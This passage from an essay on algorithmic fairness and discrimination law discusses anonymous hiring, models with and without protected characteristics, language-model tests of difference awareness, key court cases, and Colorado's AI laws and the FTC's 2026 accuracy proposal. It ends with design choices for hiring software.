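Phelps's formula predicts a change in this direction, because an employer who has less information about an individual gives more weight to the group average. A Black applicant with no convictions could no longer say so on the form, and some employers apparently guessed from his name that he might have one. Agan and Starr think the employers also overestimated the real difference in conviction rates. Because the laws hid criminal records but not race, this result is not evidence against hiding race.

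A French experiment in 2010 and 2011 hid group membership from some employers. The public employment service invited about 1,000 firms with vacancies to take part, and roughly six in ten agreed. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, who published the results in 2015, randomly assigned these firms to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without the candidate's name, address, sex and age. The researchers expected anonymity to help immigrants, the children of immigrants and people from deprived neighbourhoods. Instead, it lowered these candidates' chance of an interview from about one in ten to one in 22, and raised other candidates' chance from about one in eight to one in six.

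Behaghel and his co-authors offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered had already been treating minority candidates relatively well, so anonymity had little prejudice to remove. Recruiters who could see a name also seem to have made allowances. They might excuse a gap in employment if they knew the candidate came from a poor suburb, but with an anonymous CV they saw only the gap. The result might have been the opposite at the firms that refused to take part, which a compulsory rule would have affected most. France had passed such a rule for larger firms in 2006, but no government put it into force, and parliament made anonymity optional in 2015.

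Anonymity has worked better elsewhere. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) studied parts of the local government in Gothenburg, Sweden, that introduced anonymous applications. Women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because interviewers could tell their origin.

### Models with and without group membership

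A programmer can train a model twice on the same data, with and without the protected characteristic, and compare the results. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) did this in *Algorithmic Fairness*, using a survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 through to college. They predicted which Black and white students would earn roughly a B average or better, and imagined a college that used the predictions for admissions. With the model that included race, the admitted students had better grades overall for any given number of Black students admitted, and the college could admit more Black students for any given level of grades.

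Leaving out group membership can make predictions worse because the same facts can mean different things in different groups. Suppose many white students pay for test coaching, so their school grades predict college results better than their test scores do, while for Black students test scores are the better predictor. A model that leaves out race and is trained mostly on white students will rely on grades. If one Black applicant has better grades and another has a better test score, the model will rank the first higher, even though the second would probably do better in college. A model that includes race can rank the applicants within each group correctly.

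A more accurate ranking of applicants does not by itself increase the number of Black students admitted. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the college can also set a different cut-off for each group. If it can't, it might admit fewer Black students using the more accurate model than using the one that ignores race. They argue that colleges should pursue equality through how they use predictions, rather than by making the predictions less accurate.

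Some developers have sought a compromise by using group membership to train a model to produce more equal results, then withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues tested one such method on simulated data about 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women tended to have longer hair. The method nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. It therefore rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with less.

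The hair-length example is contrived, but something similar happened with the university applications. The real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so Lipton and his co-authors created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on these data admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The compromise method could raise this to at most 77.6%, partly by rejecting 43 students whom the first model would have admitted, including five women whose other details resembled the men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women achieved 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could make the rates almost equal with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. But separate cut-offs openly treat applicants differently because of sex, which the compromise was supposed to avoid.

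*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) defends leaving the characteristic out. It starts with logistic regression, a common method that adds up points for each trait and converts the total into a probability. If the model includes sex, it may deduct the same number of points from every woman. This changes probabilities near 50% more than those near 0% or 100%. For example, a deduction that lowers a 95% probability to 90% also lowers a 68% probability to 50%. Since many cut-offs are at 50%, a modest average difference between the sexes can change many decisions.

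For example, one model used education and sex to predict whether New Yorkers earned at least $50,000. It predicted a high income for women with at least a master's degree and for men with at least a two-year associate's degree. These groups made up 21.2% of women and 47.7% of men. When sex was left out, the model predicted a high income for 44.9% of women and 38.9% of men, and its accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

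They then compared fuller models on two sets of US census data, each with more than a million people, and on records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and in most comparisons it narrowed the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%. Many models were almost equally accurate but treated the groups very differently. An employer that claims it needs the protected characteristic for accuracy may therefore have had an almost equally accurate alternative. In American law, the model without that characteristic could count as a less discriminatory alternative.

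Höltgen and Oliver also reconstructed a program that Austria's employment service had planned to use. It would have denied costly training to job seekers with the lowest predicted chances of work, a category that contained 5% of women and 3% of men. The program deducted points for being a woman, and more for caring responsibilities, which it counted only for women. Officials said it reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Using the Swiss records and a more flexible type of model, Höltgen and Oliver put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest category. When they left out sex, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the model ranked people almost as well.

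These findings are consistent with the 25% example. Leaving out a characteristic tends to pull the groups' scores together, which helps the group with the worse record and harms the group with the better one. Women in the census data were less likely than men to have high incomes, so a blind model raised their predicted chance of having one. Women are also less likely than men to reoffend, so a blind risk score makes them look more dangerous. Leaving out sex may therefore help women who apply for training and hurt those who apply for parole.

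The evidence for unawareness also depends on the data. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that unawareness outperformed explicit fairness corrections, but on artificial loan data, in which proxies may have been weaker than in real records. Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing models with and without the protected characteristic, and asking anyone who wants to include it to justify doing so. They do not claim that unawareness is enough to make a model fair.

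### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Indirect discrimination law normally covers a neutral rule that works through a proxy, so the decision-maker can try to justify it. British and European courts make an exception when the proxy corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. The swimming rule in *James v Eastleigh* used state pension age, not sex. But between 60 and 65 every woman qualified and no man did, so the House of Lords treated the rule as if it were explicitly based on sex.

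In 2013 the UK Supreme Court applied the same idea, by three to two, to hotel owners who gave double rooms only to married couples. Same-sex couples could not then marry, so the rule excluded all of them. In EU law, using a criterion that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, is also direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that a minimum height requirement is not direct discrimination, because it excludes some men and admits some women.

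A programmer therefore cannot avoid liability in Britain just by deleting the column that records a protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, attribute the advice to delete it to the dominance of American legal analysis. They add that British law allows a decision-maker to know or consider a protected characteristic, as long as nobody is treated less favourably because of it. A model that met this condition and used sex only to improve its accuracy might be lawful, but no official guidance confirms this. The condition would be hard to meet in the 25% example, where correcting the women's scores raises the men's.

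Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that biased algorithms discriminate directly much more often than lawyers usually assume. A model may find an exact proxy for group membership that no human would have considered. It may also reproduce the prejudice of the people whose past decisions it was trained on, and a court should then treat that prejudice as the reason for the new decisions. The developer's good intentions would be no defence, since British law does not require a bad motive. If they are right, employers and lenders would usually not be allowed to justify such a system.

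The argument about exact proxies is sound but may apply to few cases. The applicants Amazon's program marked down for attending a women's college were presumably all women, although most women had not attended one. Pregnancy is similar, since only some women are pregnant, so a claim would have a good chance. Penalising the word "women's" is a less clear case, because a man can coach a women's team. In *Lee v Ashers* (2018), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat support for gay marriage as a proxy for sexual orientation, because people of every orientation support it. Most models combine many inputs, none of which matches a group exactly. A court could perhaps ask whether the combination matches one, but it would then have to decide whether a 99% match was close enough.

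*CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015) is a more serious obstacle to the argument about inherited prejudice. The Court of Appeal held that a manager who relies in good faith on a colleague's biased report does not discriminate directly, even though the colleague may have. An employer could argue that its model is in the manager's position, and that the prejudice belongs to recruiters who rejected other people years ago. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors could answer that Reynolds was able to complain about the report itself, whereas a new applicant cannot complain about decisions that did not involve her. That is a reason the law might need to change, but it does not establish that existing law covers her. She would be safer adding a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not depend on whose prejudice it was.

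### Language models that ignore relevant differences

Treating groups identically can also produce wrong answers to questions about the groups themselves. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which has applied to men but not to women. They call the ability to recognise such distinctions "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of them. A model can pass name-swapping tests this way because they count any change in the answer as bias.

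Wang and her co-authors wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half the questions in each set. Four sets concern facts, including American law. One question is which item a shop with a rule against headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because Title VII requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. The other four sets concern values, such as whether a stereotype about a disabled person is more harmful than the same assumption about someone else.

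Researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% of the maximum on the older tests, but they rarely reached 75% on the new ones, where guessing would give 33%. More capable models were better at limiting distinctions to the questions that called for them, but no better at recognising a relevant difference. Telling the models to be unbiased usually made their answers worse. Some models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was.

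The questions about facts are the stronger evidence, because some of the "right" answers about values are disputable. One set is about whether to put more effort into recruiting Black or white Americans for particular occupations, and the answer counted as correct is Black Americans wherever they are underrepresented. Someone who believes in anticlassification would reject that answer even if they knew every difference between the groups. Wang and her co-authors accept that people may choose other values, and advise against averaging the eight results.

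In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the four sets about values with newer models. On the questions about recruitment, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the expected answer in 77% of the cases that called for a distinction. When they asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, the figure fell to 5%. The researchers think that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. They therefore told the models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering.

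This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's figure to 90%, but the model now judged that group membership mattered in 97% of all the recruitment questions, although it mattered in only half of them. The model's overall accuracy on these questions fell from 60% to 52%.

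## Whether correcting unequal results is itself discrimination

The lender in the loan example could equalise its approval rates by lending to 50 applicants in each group. To keep the total at 100 loans, it would have to refuse 20 of the 70 high scorers in A and approve 20 of the 70 low scorers in B. Suppose it picks both sets of 20 at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers approved | 50 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
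| Low scorers approved | 0 of 30 | 20 of 70 |
| Borrowers who would repay | 40 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Of these 100 borrowers, 68 would repay, compared with 80 under the single cut-off. Sixteen of the 20 high scorers the lender turns away in A would have repaid, and 16 of the 20 low scorers it adds in B would default. The lender also treats people with the same score differently. A high scorer is certain to get a loan in B but has a 71% chance in A, and a low scorer has a 29% chance in B and none in A.

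### Sorting people or changing the rule

Each of the 20 refused high scorers would have got a loan as a member of B. By the but-for test in *Bostock*, group membership caused the refusal, so this is direct discrimination. The lender's good intentions would not be a defence, since the utility in *Manhart* and the council in *James v Eastleigh* also meant no harm and still lost. After *Ames*, an American court would also disregard the fact that A is the larger or better-off group. For someone who believes in anticlassification, this is enough to condemn the rule, while a defender of antisubordination would first ask whether it improves B's standing.

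Defenders of the correction can reply that the original score may reflect past injustice. Deborah Hellman argues that decision-makers have a reason not to compound an earlier wrong. One of her examples is insurers that refused cover to women whose partners had beaten them. These women were a higher risk only because someone had wronged them. If banks once refused to lend in B's neighbourhoods, a lender that marks B's members down for having few savings extends the harm in a similar way.

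This is a good reason to do something about redlining, but equal approvals are a poor remedy. The lender picks the 20 extra borrowers in B at random, so redlining may not have hurt them, and most of them would end up with a default on their records. The 20 people in A who lose loans may not have gained from redlining. The lender would make the same correction if B's scores were low only because its members were young. If the score is low because it leaves out rent, it is inaccurate for particular people, and better data would fix that directly.

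Another reply is that a lender can correct unequal results without sorting anyone by group. Suppose the lender still makes 100 loans but starts using rent records, which identify the 20 low scorers who would repay. It lends to all 20 and to 80 of the 100 high scorers, chosen at random. On average, it would approve 62 people in A and 38 in B, and 84 of the 100 would repay. Fourteen high scorers in A and six in B would lose their loans, but nobody's chances would change if they moved to the other group.

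A's approvals have still fallen from 70 to 62, and the lender may have looked for rent records because it wanted to lend to more people in B. American courts have not fully settled whether that motive makes a neutral rule discriminatory.

### Test scores adjusted by group

Starting in 1981, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, ranked many applicants by how their aptitude test results compared with those of their own racial or ethnic group. It compared Black applicants with each other, Hispanic applicants with each other, and all other applicants as a third group. An applicant from a lower-scoring group could therefore rank above someone from a higher-scoring group who had answered the same number of questions correctly.

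In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported adjusting the scores. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so it missed many applicants who would have done the job well, and it missed a larger share of the capable Black applicants than of the capable white ones. The original cut-off in the loan example produces the same pattern of errors.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII. Employers may not "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the lender's score were a hiring test, approving 50 people in each group would break this rule. So would the adjustment that achieves equalized odds, because it also treats high scorers in A worse than high scorers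 in B. The ban does not cover lending, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use race or sex this way, with a narrow exception for special lending programmes.

Courts have been more willing to allow different standards for men and women in fitness tests. Jay Bauer, an FBI trainee, did 29 push-ups when men needed 30 and women 14. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the FBI could set different numbers for men and women if both demanded the same level of fitness.

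The ban applies less clearly to a developer who trains a hiring model to produce more equal results. Congress prohibited altering a test's results by group but did not mention how employers design tests. The developer can argue that she has written a different test that treats every candidate alike. A rejected candidate can answer that the developer has built the prohibited adjustment into the scoring.

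### New Haven's discarded exams

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape. He did well enough to expect promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed but only 32% of Black candidates did, and no Black candidate ranked high enough on either exam for any of the vacancies. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results.

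In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five to four that New Haven had discriminated against the successful candidates by discarding exam results because too many of the top scorers were white. This was disparate treatment, which is allowed in such cases only if the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. New Haven had evidence of a large gap between racial groups, but the exams were related to the job and the city could not show that it had refused an equally good alternative.

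Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt the exams. A union contract required the written part to count for 60% of the score, and nobody had checked whether that weight made sense for choosing officers. Nearby Bridgeport gave more weight to the oral part and had more minority officers.

Under the same standard, a lender could not defend equal approvals by citing its original ratio of 0.43. It would need strong evidence that its cut-off was unjustified or that it had rejected a better rule. A lender that had ignored useful rent records would have such evidence, but this would justify using the records, not reserving 50 loans for each group.

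The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven could perhaps have adopted Bridgeport's weights in advance, even with the racial results in mind. Justice Scalia thought the Court was only postponing the larger question of whether disparate-impact law is itself compatible with equal protection. The federal government's present campaign against the doctrine relies heavily on that doubt.

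### The end of race-conscious admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both counted race in favour of some applicants. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that admissions are "zero-sum", so favouring some applicants disadvantages others. The same is true in the loan example, where each extra loan in B means one fewer in A. He also found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure, and objected that the programmes had no end date.

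Justice Jackson's dissent illustrates the argument from past injustice with two applicants, John and James, whose families have both lived in North Carolina since the university's founding in 1789. John, who is white, would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate from the university. James, who is Black, would be the first, because the university excluded his ancestors. Jackson thought it unfair to consider John's family connection but not the reason James lacks one.

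The majority let applicants write about how race had affected their lives, as long as the university judged each applicant's own courage or determination. James could tell his family's story, but the university could not give the same credit to every Black applicant. A person reading essays can apply this rule, but a scoring model that receives only a column for race cannot, because it has no account of the applicant's experience to assess.

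*Students for Fair Admissions* applied the Constitution and Title VI, not employment law. In 1987 the Court had let a California transport agency count sex as one factor when it promoted Diane Joyce over Paul Johnson, who had scored two points higher in an interview. That ruling did not allow fixed numbers for each sex. The later decision did not overrule it, but an employer who relied on it now would be taking a considerable risk.

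### Race-aware design

Some scholars think developers may still take account of race when they build a model. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that lawyers too readily treat all such work as affirmative action that needs special justification. A developer may have to know applicants' race to discover that the records used to build the model leave out many Black workers, or that a feature predicts well only for white workers. Repairing these faults removes a disadvantage without giving anyone a preference.

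Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly. New Haven took results away from identifiable people who had studied for an exam the city had told them to take. An applicant has no similar claim to the first model an employer builds. By this reasoning, a lender that replaces its score for next year's applicants is much safer legally than one that reruns this year's applications because it dislikes the results.

The argument is persuasive when the developer repairs an identifiable fault. It is harder to apply when she builds twenty equally accurate models and chooses one solely for its racial results. Höltgen and Oliver found that models can be almost equally accurate and still produce very different gaps between groups, so developers will often face this choice. Every applicant faces the same model, but the developer chose it for its effect on groups. Kim could answer that avoiding a needless disadvantage is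 different from wanting to harm anyone.

Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* and defends some uses of race inside a model. A college's model could use race to decide how much weight to give each applicant's test scores and school grades. Race would then help the model interpret other evidence and would not count directly for or against anyone. Hellman argues that the law does not treat every use of race as disparate treatment. For example, police may look for a suspect of a particular race when a witness has described one.

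I find this convincing as an account of accuracy, but I doubt it predicts what American courts would do. Two students with the same grades and test scores would receive different predictions because of their race, and the one with the lower prediction could invoke the but-for test. Changing the data or the target for everyone avoids that comparison.

### Positive action in Europe

European law lets member states take "positive action" to compensate for a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has limited it. Eckhard Kalanke and a female colleague both wanted to manage a section of the Bremen parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified, and Bremen's law then gave her the post automatically because women were underrepresented. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court held that Bremen had gone too far by pursuing equal representation directly, because states may only help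 people compete on equal terms.

Two years later, in *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia. That rule also preferred women among equally qualified candidates, but a man could still be promoted if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference. The court reasoned that stereotypes often lead employers to choose men over equally qualified women, and that a preference for women can offset this.

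The court does not allow the preference to extend to weaker candidates. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the first choice for a professorship at a Swedish university withdrew, and the university appointed the woman its selection board had ranked third over the man ranked second. The court rejected the rule behind the appointment, even though the rule allowed only a limited gap in merit. In *Badeck*, decided the same year, the court allowed a German state to reserve training places for women and guarantee interviews to qualified women, because neither measure determined who would get the job.

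Suppose 100 high scorers wanted loans and the lender had money for only 80. It could lend to all 30 in B and to 50 of the 70 in A, and 64 would repay, the same number as with a random draw. If the lender also allowed exceptions for individual circumstances, this policy would resemble the tie-break in *Marschall*. In the United States, a refused high scorer in A would probably still win a discrimination claim. The equal-approval rule would fail under either EU or US law, because it puts low scorers ahead of high scorers.

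British law has a similar tie-break. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group who is "as qualified as" the alternative, as long as it has no general policy of doing so. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equally qualified, then chose among them partly by protected characteristics. It rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had interviewed very well. In 2019 an employment tribunal held that the force had discriminated against him, because passing the same interview did not make the candidates equally qualified.

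Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, apply the European cases to hiring software. They cite a survey finding that suppliers most often aim for the four-fifths ratio. A developer can reach it by altering the training data, penalising unequal results during training or changing the scores afterwards. If the groups' qualifications really differ, each method makes the model undervalue some people's qualifications and overvalue others'.

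In *Marschall*, the employer first compared the candidates objectively and applied the preference only if they tied. A model of this kind builds the preference into the comparison, so nobody can tell whether two candidates were tied. *Abrahamsson* also rules out setting a minimum standard and equalising results among the candidates who meet it. Poe and El Mestari conclude that such software is probably unlawful, and call it "a high-tech evasion of law". They add that machine learning is least useful where groups differ most, because a simple quota would produce the same equal result.

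They accept some efforts to narrow a gap. An employer may measure selection rates, drop a criterion it cannot justify or recruit more widely. Their conclusion concerns models that developers force to select groups at equal or similar rates, so it would not apply to the lender's use of rent records.

The argument holds only if the training data are a sound measure of merit. The British medical school's records reflected biased selectors, so retraining its program to admit more women would have made its assessments more objective. Poe and El Mestari concede that a fairness constraint can improve accuracy when the sample is unrepresentative, but attribute this to luck. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, by contrast, think EU law should make developers justify criteria that preserve existing bias. Poe and El Mestari accuse them of confusing measures that help people compete with measures that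 dictate the result. The case law supports Poe and El Mestari on quotas, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have the better argument when the records consist of past human judgments.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies prevent unequal results before anyone complained. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and similar matters. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the systems' developers and the businesses using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from discriminatory treatment or impact. The businesses also had to assess the effects of their systems and run a risk-management programme.

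Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. In its complaint, xAI called building a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company argued that the state was forcing developers to adopt the state's views, and that the law was too vague, burdened business outside Colorado and violated equal protection.

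The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, with two equal-protection claims of its own. It argued, as it does against disparate-impact liability in general, that the law compelled developers to discriminate to avoid being sued. It also argued that the exemption authorised discrimination, because it let companies treat people differently by race as long as they were pursuing diversity.

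The pressure described in the first claim is real, because a developer that cannot tell how large a gap in approval rates will get it sued may decide that equal rates are safest. But a duty of reasonable care does not require equal results, and a lender could meet that duty by adding rent records or dropping a useless criterion. The claim would be too broad if it treated these neutral changes as discrimination.

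The second claim depends on how one reads the exemption. If it covered only advertising a job more widely, it resembled the outreach that European courts allow. If it also covered a model that added points for race, state law allowed one form of racial preference. The exemption still could not have protected an employer from a claim under Title VII, because federal law would have applied.

No court decided either claim before the legislature acted. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April at the request of both sides. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the diversity exemption, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. EPIC, a privacy group, had wanted to keep the last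 three (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies instead on notice, correction and human review. A business must tell people when it uses an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must consider the available evidence rather than simply accept the system's output.

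These rights have large gaps. A business has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data does not cover predictions or scores, so an applicant in B could have somebody else's bankruptcy removed from her file but could not demand a score that counted her rent. She might do better by showing her rent receipts to the reviewer. She could not sue over a missing notice or review, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem.

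Colorado no longer requires companies to look for unequal results in advance, but they may still be liable for them under older state discrimination laws. Developers and the businesses using their systems share liability according to fault, and neither can cite compliance with the new duties as a defence.

After the law was repealed, LawFuel reported that the lawsuit challenging it was still technically active and that the pause also covered the new law. The April order had given xAI 28 days from any new legislation or rules to file a fresh motion or complaint, according to HR Dive (2026). The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on disclosures, correction and review, and told the court that he would not enforce the new law until the rulemaking was over.

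### The proposed statement on accuracy

The federal government has also attacked such laws as a threat to accuracy. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump accused Colorado's first law of forcing AI models to "produce false results" and told the FTC to explain how federal consumer law could override such laws. The agency published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the FTC's reasoning, which starts from the ban on deceptive business practices. AI companies lead customers to expect systems that pursue the customer's objectives as accurately as they can. A company that secretly steers its system towards another objective, such as correcting a historical injustice, may therefore deceive them. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception, and a company can protect itself by disclosing the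 other objective prominently, but a disclosure buried in its terms of service is not enough.

Under the proposal, obeying a state law would not excuse undisclosed steering, and federal law might override a state law that required it. The FTC's main example is Colorado's replacement law. The agency fears that developers who may be liable for customers' discriminatory decisions will quietly alter their models to reduce that risk.

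Critics dispute both the FTC's legal theory and its evidence. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the agency identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting speech in new media. EPIC (2026) told the agency that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override the states. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

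The proposal would matter most to a supplier that sold the lender a score and secretly raised every score in B. The lender would think a borrower had an 80% chance of repaying when the true figure was lower, and would have good reason to feel cheated. A supplier that adds rent records makes the score more accurate while narrowing the gap. A lender that keeps accurate scores and openly chooses different cut-offs deceives nobody about accuracy, but if those cut-offs are discriminatory, disclosing them doesn't change that.

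### Montgomery County's magnet schools

A case now before the Supreme Court concerns a rule that never mentions race but that officials may have chosen for its racial results. Montgomery County, Maryland, runs selective programmes at four middle schools. By 2013–14, Asian American students held nearly half the places. Consultants reported in 2016 that Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented, and the county changed its admissions criteria.

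*Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026) argues on behalf of a group of parents that the county meant to reduce the number of Asian American students in its programmes. The first changes to admissions made it harder for pupils to get in if their school had many other strong pupils, and compared their test results with those at schools with similar levels of poverty. At one of the four programmes, the Asian American share of invited students fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. The parents sued in 2020.

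The county then switched to a lottery for every student who scored at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test, again measured against schools with similar poverty levels. According to data the parents obtained, a student at one of the richest schools needed a math score at the 93rd percentile for the whole district, while a student at one of the poorest needed only the 60th. Many Asian American students attend the richer schools. The county's lawyers call the system "a colorblind lottery" in a brief quoted in ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

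The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding what the county intended. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, applied a rule that required the parents to show first that Asian American students' share of places was smaller than their share of applications. The parents could not, because these students' share of places was still larger. Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia do not require parents to show this, so the outcome of a case like this depends on where the school is.

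Suppose a public lender adopted the rent-record rule specifically to reduce A's share of its loans. A's approvals would drop from 70 to 62, but its members would still get 62% of the loans while submitting 50% of the applications. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, their discrimination claim would fail even if the officials had written down their purpose. In a similar dispute about a Virginia high school, Justice Alito objected in 2024 that this makes intentional discrimination constitutional "so long as it is not too severe".

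The objection is sound because equal protection is a right of individuals. The Supreme Court had already rejected the idea in *Connecticut v. Teal* that a good result for a group as a whole excuses an unlawful barrier to some of its members. A child who loses a place because officials wanted fewer students of her race has a complaint, no matter how many others of her race got in.

Even if the parents won on this point, they would still have to prove that the county adopted its rule because of the effect on a group, and not merely in spite of it. The Supreme Court set that test in the case about Massachusetts veterans. The county can say that it wanted to find able children in poor schools, because those children's scores may understate what they can do. The parents cite board members who said that they wanted the programmes to reflect the community's make-up, and that "controls" were needed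 because blind expansion would change nothing.

Courts have also not settled whether wanting a more representative school counts as a discriminatory purpose. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2007 that school boards may pursue diversity by neutral means, such as choosing where to build schools and how to draw attendance zones, because these do not sort individual children by race. The parents can cite Chief Justice Roberts's warning in *Students for Fair Admissions* that universities cannot do indirectly what they cannot do directly. He was discussing application essays, and the Court has not said how far the warning extends.

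On 19 October, the Supreme Court accepted a narrower question in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). It will decide whether people challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that their group's share of admissions fell below its share of applicants. The parents' brief is due on 10 December and the county's on 19 January 2027, so a ruling is likely by the summer. If the parents win, their case can return to the lower courts, which would finally have to examine why the county changed its rules.

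## Designing a decision system that meets both goals

A company that builds software to shortlist job applicants has to choose an outcome to predict, records to train the software on, facts about each applicant to use, a training objective and a cut-off. It also has to decide what human reviewers may change and how to check the results after release. Several of these choices depend on whether the company is allowed to use data on applicants' race, sex or age.

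### Three uses of group data

A model that takes group membership as an input can score two otherwise identical people differently. A developer can also use the groups of past applicants to train a model that scores new applicants without using their group membership. An auditor can compare the finished model's results across groups without giving the model any group data.

Using group membership as an input carries the most legal risk. A rejected applicant may be able to show that the same model would have accepted her if she had belonged to another group, which is direct discrimination under the but-for test.

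The legal risk is lower in training, because no applicant's own group changes her score, but it still depends on what the developer does with the data. Repairing faulty records, which Pauline Kim defends, is fairly safe. Penalising the model until it selects both groups equally often is riskier, because a court might treat this as the score adjustment that Congress banned in 1991.

An audit carries the least risk because measuring a result doesn't change it. The US guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule even tell employers to keep records of how their tests affect each race and sex. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, but that permission doesn't cover decisions about a particular person. The risk rises when an employer acts on what it finds, as New Haven did when it threw out its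 exam results. But an employer that finds a large gap and does nothing has created evidence that a future claimant could use.

### From the outcome to the cut-off

The choice of which outcome to predict can do more harm than any later step. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

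An employer that wants to know who will do the job well makes a mistake if it predicts which applicants past managers would have hired. Choosing a better outcome to predict serves both goals, because it makes the decision more relevant and removes a disadvantage without sorting anyone by group. The legal risk lies mostly in continuing to predict the wrong outcome, because an employer will struggle to justify a test that does so.

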